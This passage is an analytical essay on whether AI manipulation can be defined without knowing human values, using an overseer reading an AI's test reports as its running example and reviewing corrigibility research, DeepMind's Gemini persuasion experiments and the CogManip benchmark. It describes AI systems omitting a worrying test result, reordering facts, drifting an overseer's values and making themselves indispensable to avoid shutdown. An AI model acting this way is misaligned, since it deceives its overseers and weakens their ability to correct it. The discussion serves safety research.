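The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed a similar hope about corrigibility as a whole. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, his entry on the website Arbital, suggests that corrigibility may have a compact core that doesn't depend on the details of what humans value. If so, aliens who wanted to build a corrigible AI would need the same core. Roughly, the AI would think of itself as unfinished and possibly flawed, and would accept that someone outside it was trying to finish building it. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, has built a research program on this hope. He told Robert Wiblin in an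 interview that the idea is to train an AI to defer to human control as its only objective, without giving it any moral values.

Whether an objective standard for manipulation requires values depends on the norm. Suppose an AI tests a company's new software systems, and an overseer, Nadia, reads its reports and decides whether to release each one. The table lists what the AI would have to know to avoid manipulating her.

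| Norm or condition | What the AI has to know | Does this include what Nadia values? |
|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs should be true | The facts about the system | No |
| Good evidence should support her beliefs | The test results, what she already knows and how she will understand the report | No |
| She should attend to what is relevant | What she is deciding, and what is at stake | Yes |
| Her emotions should be fitting | What is dangerous, wrong or lost, and what matters to her | Yes |
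| Pressure shouldn't make her act against her own judgment | Which option she thinks best, and by how much | Yes, though the AI needn't decide whether she is right |
| Barnhill's clause: the influence typically or probably works against her interests | What her interests are | Yes |

The first two rows support the hope. An AI can report that a system crashed in three of 200 runs without knowing anything about Nadia. To give her good evidence, it needs to know something about what she already knows, but not what she wants. Saying that a system "passed the standard test" would be clear to an engineer who knows the test is easy, but it could mislead a manager who doesn't.

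The other rows are less encouraging. A flaw that might delete customers' photographs warrants more alarm if the photographs matter to the customers. How much they matter may be an objective fact, but it is a fact about people, not software. Judging pressure also requires knowledge of people. Suppose the AI truthfully tells Nadia that if she shuts it down tonight, she'll have to redo a week's work by hand. If she still thinks it best to shut it down, but gives in because she can't face the work, she acts akratically. To foresee this, the AI has to know how strongly she favors shutting it down. Checking any structural norm takes this kind of knowledge.

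A corrigible AI also has to avoid some kinds of influence that involve no mistake. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI can escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. If it makes sure the company would collapse without it, Nadia would be right to leave it on, so in Noggle's terms she has been trapped rather than tricked. Carey and Everitt therefore require a safe AI to be "cautious", which means that shutting it down must not leave people worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. But to know whether people are worse off, we again need to know what is good for them.

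### A report that leaves out a test

The norm of relevance causes the most trouble, even for an AI that only ever reports test results. Suppose that before any testing, a new system has a 10 percent chance of having a serious flaw. The AI runs two tests. The first result is reassuring because it is half as likely if the system has the flaw as if it doesn't. The second is worrying because it is three times as likely if the system has the flaw. The likelihood ratios are therefore 1/2 and 3. Assume also that the tests are independent, both for systems with the flaw and for systems without it.

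To update a probability, we convert it to odds, multiply by the likelihood ratio and convert back.

1. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9.
2. After the reassuring test, the odds are 1 to 18, which is a probability of 1/19, or about 5.3 percent.
3. After the worrying test, the odds are 3 to 18, or 1 to 6, which is a probability of 1/7, or about 14.3 percent.

Now suppose the AI reports only the reassuring test. Everything it tells Nadia is true, and she concludes that the chance of a flaw is 5.3 percent. Whether this affects her decision depends on how much risk she will accept.

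| Nadia stops the release if the risk is above | If she hears about the first test only | If she hears about both tests | Does the omission change her decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | She stops it | She stops it | No |
| 10 percent | She goes ahead | She stops it | Yes |
| 30 percent | She goes ahead | She goes ahead | No |

Nadia's limit depends on her values. Let *b* be the benefit of releasing a sound system and *c* the harm of releasing a flawed one, and suppose stopping the release neither gains nor loses anything. If *p* is the probability of a flaw, she should go ahead when (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *b*/(*b* + *c*). A limit of 10 percent therefore means that she considers a flawed release nine times as bad as a sound one is good. A limit of 2 percent means 49 times as bad, and a limit of 30 percent means a little over twice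 as bad.

The omission changes her decision only if her limit is between 5.3 and 14.3 percent, which means she considers a flawed release between 6 and 18 times as bad as a sound one is good. Whether the second test matters to her decision therefore depends on her values, which the AI cannot learn from any amount of testing.

A defender of the hope has a good answer to this case. Whatever Nadia's limit is, the evidence supports 14.3 percent, but the AI has left her believing 5.3 percent. That violates the norm of good evidence. The AI can see this without knowing anything about her values, and it should report both tests.

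The answer works because we assumed that Nadia wants to know whether the system has a serious flaw. A real AI might have evidence about thousands of other questions, such as how much electricity the system uses, how well it handles Welsh and whether its icons look dated. If a report covered them all, Nadia would probably miss the worrying test. The AI has to choose which questions are worth her attention, and those are only the ones whose answers could matter to her or to the people she is responsible for. Even calling a flaw "serious" requires some view about which failures matter.

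Yudkowsky argues in *Humean degree of freedom* (2016) that if you ask an AI to tell you about any "important impacts" of an action, the answer depends on your preferences, which may be complicated and hard for the AI to identify. We can therefore separate two kinds of relevance. A test result is relevant to a question if it changes the probability of an answer, regardless of anyone's values. A question is relevant to a decision if the answer could change what the person ought to do, which usually depends on values.

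### Criterion and guide to action

An AI can't apply an objective standard directly, even where the standard requires no knowledge of values. The standard is a criterion, which determines whether something is good or bad, rather than a guide people can follow when deciding what to do. For example, an investment is profitable if it makes money, but investors can't use that criterion to choose investments because they don't know next year's prices. They have to rely on their own forecasts.

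An AI, like the people Noggle had in mind, can be sure only of its own view of what someone else ought to believe. Suppose its rule is never to move Nadia's beliefs further from what the evidence supports. To follow it, the AI has to use its own estimate of what the evidence supports, so if it calculates 14.3 percent, it will try to get her to believe 14.3 percent. Under a manipulator-relative rule, the AI would try not to move her beliefs away from what it *thinks* the evidence supports, and it would give her the same report.

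So when an AI is deciding what to say, it should make the same choice under either standard, but what it should do beforehand may differ. An objective standard gives an AI that isn't sure of its calculation a reason to check it, while a manipulator-relative standard requires only sincerity.

The standards also give different verdicts when the AI is wrong. Suppose a software bug makes it misread the second test as reassuring. It sincerely tells Nadia that both tests went well, and it words the report soothingly because it thinks she worries too much. It hasn't manipulated her by the manipulator-relative standard, but it has by an objective standard, at least if the soothing words count as the nonrational means that Jason Hanna's version requires.

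An auditor who uses an objective standard can compare the AI's reports with the original test records and ignore what the AI believed, much as a consumer agency checks an advertisement. Carey and Everitt give a similar reason for defining their own version of corrigibility by what an AI does. Under the 2015 definition, an AI must not *attempt* to manipulate. That is partly about intentions, so applying the definition directly would probably require a formal theory of intention. A definition based on behavior is easier to test because it doesn't require access to the AI's inner workings.

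But auditors also have to rely on their own estimate of the truth, so an audit catches the AI's mistakes only when the auditor doesn't share them. If the bug is in the testing equipment, the records will be wrong and the auditor will approve a misleading report.

### Truthfulness and full disclosure

Some researchers try to avoid the problem of values by requiring an AI to tell the truth and leaving the rest to its overseers. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, sets out a mathematical design of this kind. The AI has five goals in order of priority, with weights meant to keep its ordinary task from outweighing the safety goals. It should

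1. wait for human approval before acting;
2. keep its off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid irreversible side effects; and
5. do its ordinary task.

For the third goal, the AI scores +1 if every message it sends is true of the world and of its own observations, and −1 otherwise. The scoring rule does not refer to what the overseers want. Nayebi presents the design as an advance on earlier work, including Carey and Everitt's, which assumed we could write down what is good for the humans involved.

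However, an AI that sends no messages also scores +1, and so does one that tells Nadia about the reassuring test but not the worrying one. The truthfulness condition rules out lies but doesn't require the AI to volunteer anything.

Nayebi also proves that the design benefits people on average, but the proof assumes a "vigilant" overseer, an idea from Carey and Everitt. A vigilant overseer stops the AI whenever, given what she has seen and heard, letting it continue would be worse on average than stopping it. That average depends on how the AI actually behaves, so if the AI habitually hides bad results, a vigilant Nadia has to allow for that. She would take its silence about the second test as bad news and work out that the risk is 14.3 percent after all. A real overseer who doesn't know that there was a second test, or that the AI hides things, can't do this. The proof therefore doesn't show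 that truthfulness is enough to protect an ordinary overseer from selective reporting.

The obvious improvement is to require full disclosure as well. This works when there are two tests, but disclosing thousands of findings may bury what matters, much as a red herring does. In *How much can value learning be disentangled?*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that an AI could manipulate people even while telling them the whole truth and nothing but the truth, by choosing the order of the facts.

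The order shouldn't matter to someone who updates probabilities correctly. If Nadia hears about the worrying test first, her estimate rises from 10 to 25 percent, and the reassuring test then lowers it to the same 14.3 percent. But people get tired and form first impressions. If she skims the second half of the report, her final estimate may stay near 25 percent, or near 5.3 percent if the reassuring test came first.

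A company could reduce this problem by taking such choices away from the AI, for example by requiring every report to begin with the combined probability and list the worst results first. That seems sensible for routine safety tests, where people know in advance what they want to find out. It would help much less when an AI has to explain something new, because someone must decide what to simplify and what to emphasize.

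### The valet and the photo albums

Armstrong (2018) had already argued in *The limits of corrigibility* that manipulation depends on human values. He imagines a valet whose employer, an aging billionaire, is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums to help him decide. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could influence the will just by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. It would be better to choose a representative sample, and better still to ask the billionaire what he wants to base his decision on and choose pictures that bear on that.

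Armstrong then makes the case harder. The billionaire claims to care only about whether his grandnephews are kind, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? Or perhaps the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but has a very inaccurate idea of what he was like then. It isn't clear whether the valet should serve the man as he is, as he was or as he thinks he was.

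Armstrong's argument can be put as a choice between two ways of defining manipulation.

1. We could define it by its methods, and forbid an AI to trick, threaten or emotionally abuse people. But a very persuasive AI might be able to convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, without using any method on the list.
2. We could define it by its results, and compare what a person ends up believing and valuing with what they ideally should. But then the AI has to work out what people should value.
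3. An AI that has worked this out could simply do what is best by those values, so corrigibility would add very little.

Carey and Everitt reach a similar conclusion more formally. Their definitions of a vigilant overseer and a cautious AI both refer to what is really good for the human. They call these concepts "value-laden" and accept that if we could give an AI a complete description of what is good for people, it would hardly need their instructions.

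The third step of the argument seems too quick, though. An AI may know enough about Nadia to write her a fair report without knowing enough to make her decision. It can decide whether to mention the second test knowing only that she might consider a flawed release between six and 18 times as bad as a sound one is good. To decide whether to release the system, it has to know whether she would put the figure above or below six, and be right about the probability of a flaw and everything else that matters to her. Similarly, a good secretary can know what an employer will want to hear about without knowing enough to run the company.

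Knowing people's values also doesn't stop an AI from manipulating them. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user tells it. Because it has worked out what the user really wants, it still shuts down when it should. Someone who cared only about the result might be satisfied, but the user has lost control of the chatbot. A user who just wanted it to obey would be worse off than if it had shut down.

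### What the AI is trying to do

*The limits of corrigibility*, by Armstrong, criticized Paul Christiano's work on alignment. Christiano replied in the comments that we can judge manipulation by what the AI is trying to do, as well as by its superficial methods or long-term results. If he asked an AI what it hoped to achieve in a conversation, and it answered that it wanted to get him to believe something, he could tell it to stop. To go on manipulating him, it would have to ignore the instruction or lie, and keeping up the lie would require many more lies. He thought this would give us a fairly clear test.

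Wei Dai, another researcher, replied with a case in which an honest AI thinks its user ought to value something new and offers to explain the arguments for and against. But its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased, and trying to make the arguments easy to understand also makes them very persuasive. The user can ask as many questions as he likes, get honest answers to all of them and still end up with the wrong values. This AI is like a sincere misleader, but may be far more convincing than any human one.

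Dai thought that small errors in an AI's understanding of how people want their values to develop could build up into large ones. Christiano accepted that such errors could happen, but considered them a separate and less urgent problem. People also make moral mistakes when they think for themselves, and he suggested that changes in work, schooling, family and religion over the last few centuries may have done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse.

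Rohin Shah, who also thought that motives matter, discussed a case in which the billionaire wants help choosing a charity and the AI encourages him to focus on administrative costs. Shah considered the AI incorrigible if it did this because charities were then easier for it to compare. He thought the same advice was fine if the AI gave it because it had noticed that the billionaire was frugal, though ideally it would describe several approaches and ask the billionaire which he preferred.

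Shah's test is much closer to a manipulator-relative standard, or to Klenk's account, than to an objective one. It explains why the same advice can be innocent or manipulative. But an AI would still need to know about values, since it can't tailor its advice to a frugal man without knowing that he is frugal. The test also doesn't solve Dai's case, because the AI there has no bad motive.

Another option is to remove the AI's motive to manipulate, which doesn't require defining manipulation. Carey and Everitt discuss "indifference" methods, which adjust an AI's rewards so that it gains nothing by encouraging or preventing a shutdown. This AI has no reason to hide the worrying test from Nadia. But it also has no particular reason to tell her about it because, as Carey and Everitt note, these methods don't give an AI an incentive to inform people properly.

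### When an AI changes what people want

Recent work has concentrated on desires, the weakest part of an objective standard. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that nobody has found a principled difference between changing people's goals in a good way (counsel) and in a bad way (manipulation). He suspects there may be no such difference, or none that would be useful for designing AI.

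According to Byrnes, we ordinarily think of free will as something that starts a chain of causes without having a cause. If Bob deceives someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will, not hers, so we say he manipulated her. But people's decisions do have causes, including their upbringing, their biology and what others tell them. The better an AI can predict how these causes will affect someone, the less sense it makes, in Byrnes's view, to ask whether the person or the AI is responsible for what the person wants.

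Byrnes considers several ways to draw the line without this idea of free will.

- *Comparing people with how they would be if the AI did nothing.* In 2024, Harms suggested penalizing an AI for any change it makes to people's values, because he didn't know how to separate good changes from bad ones. He admitted that this would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what people want, though he later said that this might be an overstatement.
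- *Comparing them with how they would be after ideal reflection.* An AI would manipulate people if it moved them away from the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time and in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but isn't sure that such reflection would have a definite result, and doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.
- *Making the AI indifferent to what people end up wanting.* Byrnes thinks this would make it a bad teacher. To explain something difficult, it has to notice when people are confused and try to put them right, and what they believe affects what they want.

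These difficulties are serious for desires but less so for beliefs. Othello's belief is false whether or not anyone has free will. One commenter on the post made a similar point by defining deception as communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give someone incorrect beliefs. Byrnes replied that he hadn't meant to rest everything on free will, only to show that we shouldn't assume manipulation has a clear definition.

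Another commenter, John Wentworth, gave a reason to expect one. He suggested that any general intelligence has to divide problems into smaller ones. If each part of its mind could rewrite the other parts' goals to get its own job done, the mind would never finish anything complicated, so a successful mind must already contain some rule against this. Byrnes wasn't convinced. He thinks a man who needs to dry his sweater before going out avoids shrinking it in a hot dryer because he remembers throughout that he wants to look nice, not because a rule stops one part of his mind from rewriting another's goals.

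Nadia's case shows what an objective standard would miss. Suppose she accepts risks of up to 10 percent when she starts working with the AI. Over the next year, it never tells her anything false. It often mentions how much good the company's systems do and what delays have cost, and it answers fully when she asks about accidents. By the end of the year, she accepts risks of up to 30 percent. When the AI tells her about both tests, she correctly concludes that the chance of a flaw is 14.3 percent and releases the system, which she would have stopped under her original limit.

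Her belief about the flaw matches the evidence, and her decision fits her own values. To tell whether the AI manipulated her, we would have to know whether her new limit is worse than her old one. If she used to be too timid, the AI corrected a mistake, but if she used to be sensible, it may have manipulated her by drawing her attention to the benefits too often. Facts about the software can't settle this, because it depends on how bad a flawed release is. Her new values are also a poor guide, since the AI helped to form them.

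### Asking the overseers

An AI that doesn't know what its overseers consider relevant could ask them. Armstrong thought the valet should do this, and LessWrong lists a similar idea among its research problems. When a person could have meant more than one thing, the AI should ask which they meant instead of guessing. This seems the best solution for many everyday purposes. If Nadia says she stops a release when the risk is above 10 percent, the AI knows it must tell her about the second test.

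But her answer is as useful to a manipulative AI as to an honest one. An AI trying to get her to release the system now knows to keep her estimate below 10 percent and to hide the second test. Nadia would therefore be safer setting the reporting rules before the tests and having someone else compare the reports with the records. She might ask to hear about every result with a likelihood ratio above 2 or below 1/2. The AI would then have to report the worrying test without knowing her limit.

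Rules of this kind work only for questions that Nadia has thought of. Suppose the AI discovers that the system can copy its users' private messages. Nadia can't have asked to hear about this unless she knew it was possible. The AI could ask whether she wants to know about this sort of thing, but the question itself would tell her. It also can't ask about everything it has discovered, so it must still decide which questions are worth her time, which again requires some idea of what she cares about. A rough idea may be enough. Nearly everyone would want to know about the messages, so the AI needn't understand Nadia very well to see that she would too.

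Asking can also influence the answer. A commenter on *How much can value learning be disentangled?* thought it difficult to separate manipulating people even from asking them about their preferences. "Would you like to hear about minor technical issues?" invites a different answer from "Would you like to hear about possible failures?", even if both questions are about the same test. And people don't always describe their values accurately, as the example of the billionaire who claimed to care only about kindness shows.

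A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested a more ambitious version of the proposal, which is to tell an obedient AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases so that the user can decide. If the AI slightly preferred a future full of pink ponies, it would have to admit that it kept describing ponies attractively, and the user could tell it to stop. The commenter thought that if the user didn't mind, they would probably like a future with ponies.

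Another commenter doubted that this would protect anyone. The AI might win people over to ponies in ways they wouldn't recognize as manipulation at the time, even if they would have been horrified to hear the whole process described beforehand. It might also influence whether they ever asked the right question. The first commenter replied that an AI that really wanted to follow the instruction wouldn't look for ways around it. If so, the user's safety depends on the AI's motives as well as on the instruction. A related argument on LessWrong is that if an AI still has a strong incentive to manipulate people, penalizing "manipulation" will encourage it to get the same result in some way that the definition doesn't cover.

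Finally, an AI that asks Nadia what is relevant and follows her answer applies a target-relative standard, not an objective one. The two standards usually give the same result, but Nadia can be wrong. Suppose she says she doesn't want to hear about tests in languages other than English, because she has forgotten that a third of the company's customers speak Spanish. If the AI leaves out a serious failure in Spanish, it respects her instructions but lets her overlook something that matters by her own standards. If it decides for itself what she ought to care about, it takes over part of her job. It could instead remind her once about the Spanish-speaking customers and then do as she says, as a good employee would. A reminder works here because she has forgotten a fact. If she remembers the customers and simply doesn't care about them, the AI can't correct her by giving her more information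 about the software.

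## Definitions of manipulation used for AI systems

Companies that test AI systems and lawmakers who regulate them need a definition of manipulation even though philosophers haven't agreed on one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that the possible definitions depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, but not on whether the target makes a mistake. Some later definitions mention mistakes, but the tests based on them mostly measure things that are easier to observe, such as which tactics a chatbot uses or how often people change their minds.

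### Google DeepMind's experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) borrow directly from Noggle to define manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening someone's capacity to reason, which induces what Noggle calls a "faulty mental state". This sounds like the mistake account, on which manipulation works by introducing a mistake. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

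Each participant considered a question about public policy, finance or health. For example, some decided whether the police should use live facial recognition, and others divided an imaginary sum between a steady investment fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, people chose between two invented supplements. Participants marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic in one of three ways, and then marked their opinion again.

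1. Some read a set of cards that favored one side.
2. Some discussed the topic with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal of winning them over to one side, but told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
3. Some discussed it with a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

To measure the manipulative process, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Gemini used at least one of them in 30.3 percent of its responses when told to use them, and in 8.8 percent when given only the hidden goal.

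The researchers measured changes of belief in two ways. People who were neutral or already leaned toward the side that the cards or Gemini favored counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to that side's end of the scale. People who leaned the other way counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. The table gives the percentage of eligible people who did each, calculated from the study's counts.

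| Change of belief | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: stronger belief | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Policy: stronger belief | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Health: stronger belief | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |

Participants could also act on their opinions. After talking to Gemini about finance, 60 percent of the second group and 62 percent of the third staked some of a small cash bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52 percent of those who had read cards. In the policy experiments, 39 percent of the second group and 40 percent of the third agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34 percent of those who had read cards. Gemini had no clear effect on what people did in the health experiments.

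In the policy conversations, the instructions more than tripled the share of responses that contained manipulative tactics, but people changed their minds about equally often with or without the instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning outsiders and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. These are only correlations. Guilt trips may put people off, or Gemini may have used them when someone was already resisting. Either way, counting tactics is a poor way to measure how much a chatbot influences people, and the researchers are right to recommend measuring the two separately.

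### Did anyone make a mistake?

This design does not test whether the participants ended up in a faulty mental state. A participant counts as influenced if they move toward the side the researchers assigned, whether or not that side is right. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, calling their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because good arguments may have caused some of the changes.

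The investment experiment shows why this matters. In the British and American versions, the steady fund might gain 8 percent in a good year and lose 2 percent in a bad one, while the risky fund might gain or lose 25 percent or more. The researchers asked people which division of their money would make the most profit over five years. If both funds have the same chance *p* of a good year, and the risky fund gains or loses exactly 25 percent, the steady fund's average return, in percent, is 8*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 2, and the risky fund's is 25*p* − 25(1 − *p*), or 50*p* − 25. The risky fund does better on average only if *p* is above 57.5 percent.

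The descriptions don't give *p*. If half of all years are good, the steady fund gains 3 percent a year on average and the risky fund gains nothing, so a chatbot that talks someone out of the risky fund has corrected a mistake. If 70 percent are good, the steady fund averages 5 percent and the risky fund 10 percent, so the same conversation has left the person with a worse belief about which fund is more profitable. The study would count the conversation as successful influence in both cases.

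A test of whether people made a mistake would need a third number besides a person's opinions before (*b*) and after (*a*) the conversation: the opinion that all the relevant evidence supports (*s*). The conversation has made the belief worse if *a* is further from *s* than *b* is. Suppose someone starts at 40 and the evidence supports 60. She changes sides whether a chatbot moves her to 65 or to 95, but 65 is much closer to 60 than her starting point was, while 95 is further away.

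Another problem is that the cards used for comparison were also one-sided, so their readers were in much the same position as the customer who saw only the seven favorable studies of a remedy. By an objective standard, the cards may have manipulated some of them. The experiments therefore show how much more a conversation with Gemini influences people than one-sided reading does, not how much more it influences them than a fair account of the evidence would.

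Researchers could fix some of this by asking factual questions with known answers and comparing one-sided conversations with balanced ones. That would also help show whether AI systems are as good at giving people false beliefs as true ones, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says is unknown. It would be much harder for policy questions, where people disagree about what *s* is. Ethics also limits these experiments, since researchers can't deliberately do participants serious harm. In this study, the researchers invented the funds and supplements and told everyone the truth afterwards.

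The definitions of some of the eight tactics include a test for mistakes. The researchers define an appeal to fear as arousing *excessive* negative emotions by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones, so a proportionate warning doesn't count. Maligning includes blaming people without sufficient justification. But the definition of an appeal to guilt covers making someone feel that they have done something wrong, even if they have. If a user shows a chatbot a cruel message he has sent his sister, and the chatbot points out how much the message will have hurt her, the chatbot may be appealing to guilt he ought to feel.

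The language model used to detect the tactics may also have been unreliable at judging whether a warning was exaggerated. It was 95 percent accurate on clear examples, but its labels matched those of lay raters only 57 percent of the time on a harder set made up largely of borderline cases. Experts who reviewed a small sample agreed more with the model than with the lay raters, but their agreement with the model was still weak (0.15, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

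### CogManip and the carbon monoxide alarm

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) relies much more heavily on tactics. It is a benchmark, or standardized test, with 1,000 scenarios in which someone asks an AI for help with, for example, a purchase, a career choice or an emotional problem. Another language model plays the person. The AI under test receives a hidden goal and a description of the person's weaknesses, and the two models talk for four turns. A judge, also a language model, then scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, including fabrication, false urgency and emotional blackmail.

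Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average totals above 30 out of 150, significantly higher than the other nine. GPT-5.4 is about as capable as those four but scored lower, so a very capable model needn't score badly.

The judge has both a definition of each tactic and a rule for recognizing it, and the two don't always match. For example, the definition of false urgency is creating "groundless panic" about time limits, scarcity or missed opportunities. The rule refers to phrases such as "must act immediately" that deprive people of time to reflect and push them into impulsive decisions, but it doesn't require the urgency to be false.

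Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his carbon monoxide alarm is sounding and he has a headache, but it's cold outside and he would rather wait until morning. The chatbot tells him to get out immediately, because waiting could kill him. This puts him under time pressure and is meant to stop him from thinking it over, so it fits the rule. But he really is in danger, and his fear and haste are fitting. By a mistake test, the chatbot has corrected his mistake. If it had instead told him soothingly that there was no hurry, it would have scored nothing for false urgency while leaving him with a belief that might kill him. (A judge might still penalize that answer under another heading, such as playing down a risk.)

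A sensible judge might use the definition and ignore the rule in the alarm case, but Yue and colleagues instruct it to score even slight signs of a planned tactic and not to give zeros lightly. One of their results suggests that the rules count some innocent behavior as manipulation. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency fell, but its scores for obfuscation and tactical deception rose. The researchers suggest that this may reflect cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation. This is plausible because the obfuscation rule covers failing to choose between A and B for two turns in a row. An honest adviser will do that whenever A and B are about equally good.

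CogManip also measures the effect on the simulated person by scoring how well they keep their independent judgment. This score tends to fall as the manipulation score rises, with a correlation of −0.89 between averages for each model and type of scenario. But the same judge gives both scores after reading the same conversation, so finding a lot of manipulation may make it more likely to find a loss of independence. Like the DeepMind experiments, the benchmark also doesn't distinguish between someone who changes their whole way of thinking about a problem because they have learned something and someone who has been led astray.

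### Hidden influence and significant harm

Other definitions concern what the target knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation roughly as changing people's beliefs or behavior without their full awareness or consent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective that is hidden from them.

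Making people aware of manipulation can reduce its effect. Smith and her colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives as they talked. Their beliefs shifted 78 percent less toward the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface.

The remaining 22 percent is a problem for the definition. Suppose a woman can see in the interface exactly what a chatbot is trying to make her believe and how, and she comes to believe it anyway. The chatbot hasn't manipulated her by this definition, because its objective is no longer hidden, but it may well have by a mistake test. People often know that someone is guilt-tripping them and still feel much guiltier than they should.

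Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines several of these ideas in its ban on certain manipulative uses of AI. Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, because the ban applies only to practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. But the system must also use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and these must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. This distortion can be the system's objective or merely its effect, so the company needn't have aimed at it.

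The condition about informed decisions is close to an objective standard, because whether someone is well informed doesn't depend on what the company thinks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban bring it even closer by contrasting manipulation with lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it has to be transparent and give people relevant and accurate information.

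The ban requires significant harm, so it is much narrower than the mistake account. If a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a five-euro discount ends tonight, and he buys something he didn't want, it has led him into a mistake, but he has lost only five euros. Requiring significant harm is reasonable for a ban with large penalties, and other consumer laws may cover the case. But a general definition shouldn't require it, because that would exclude most guilt trips, which do no significant harm either.

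Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act will probably miss some serious cases too. It covers harms that accumulate over time, but a chatbot can worsen someone's mental state over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook also doubts that telling users they are talking to an AI will protect them, because they can become attached to it anyway, and some evidence suggests that such labels increase trust. This doesn't contradict the results of Smith and her colleagues, whose interface gave people far more information than that. A mistake test also has difficulty with slow changes. If a depressed man becomes slightly more hopeless after each conversation, the fault may be too small to detect in any one of them, so someone would have to compare his outlook at the start with his outlook months later.

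### Developers' own rules

AI developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but accepts that firm commitments are sometimes better, for instance where their absence would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Under the January 2026 version, Claude may appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only in ways that are accurate and relevant.

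These two conditions closely match an objective standard. An appeal to fear is accurate if the danger is real, and relevant if the danger matters to the decision. A chatbot that tells the man with the carbon monoxide alarm to get out meets both conditions. Jack's reminder to Jill about possible layoffs fails the second if money has nothing to do with whose family they visit. But the wording doesn't mention proportion. A chatbot could remind a smoker about lung cancer in every conversation until he was too anxious to sleep, and each reminder would be accurate and relevant.

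In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec barred the company's models from pursuing an agenda of their own by steering users, for example through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. This rule is mainly about what the model is trying to do. It is closer to Klenk's account, on which manipulators don't choose their methods in order to reveal reasons, than to a test of whether users end up mistaken.

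| Definition or test | What it depends on | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, definition | Getting around someone's reasoning, which puts them in a faulty state | Unclear, because it doesn't specify whose norms make a state faulty |
| Akbulut and colleagues, experiments | Eight tactics, and movement toward an assigned side | Objective for some tactics, such as appeals to fear, but none for changes of belief |
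| Yue and colleagues | Fifteen tactics | Mixed. Agreeing with a user's error counts only if the model knows it is an error, which is manipulator-relative |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The target's awareness or consent | None of the three |
| Smith and colleagues | A hidden objective | None of the three |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Technique, impaired decisions and significant harm | Partly objective |
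| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Whether emotional appeals are accurate and relevant | Objective in its wording |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | Whether the model has an agenda of its own | Closest to Klenk's account |

### Manipulation without intention

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that trickery accounts fit generative AI badly because they require an intention to lead someone astray. He makes the same objection to Noggle's 2020 definition of manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. He accepts that these accounts work when a criminal uses AI to write text messages that seem to come from a relative in trouble, since the criminal plainly intends to trick people, but he thinks they miss two other kinds of case.

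A person can use AI to manipulate people without realizing it, as when a website owner lets an algorithm choose whichever page design sells the most. Manipulation can also come from the AI system itself, when nobody is using it to manipulate anyone. If AI systems have no intentions, or none that we can identify, a theory that requires an intention can't count this second case as manipulation.

This is a good objection to any theory that defines manipulation as an attempt. It doesn't affect an objective test of the influence itself, or Noggle's 2025 definition, which doesn't require an attempt. Suppose the best-selling design warns subscribers that they will "lose everything" if they cancel, when they would keep all their files. Thousands of people believe the warning and keep paying. We can establish that their belief is false, and that the page caused it, without knowing what the owner or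 the software was trying to do.

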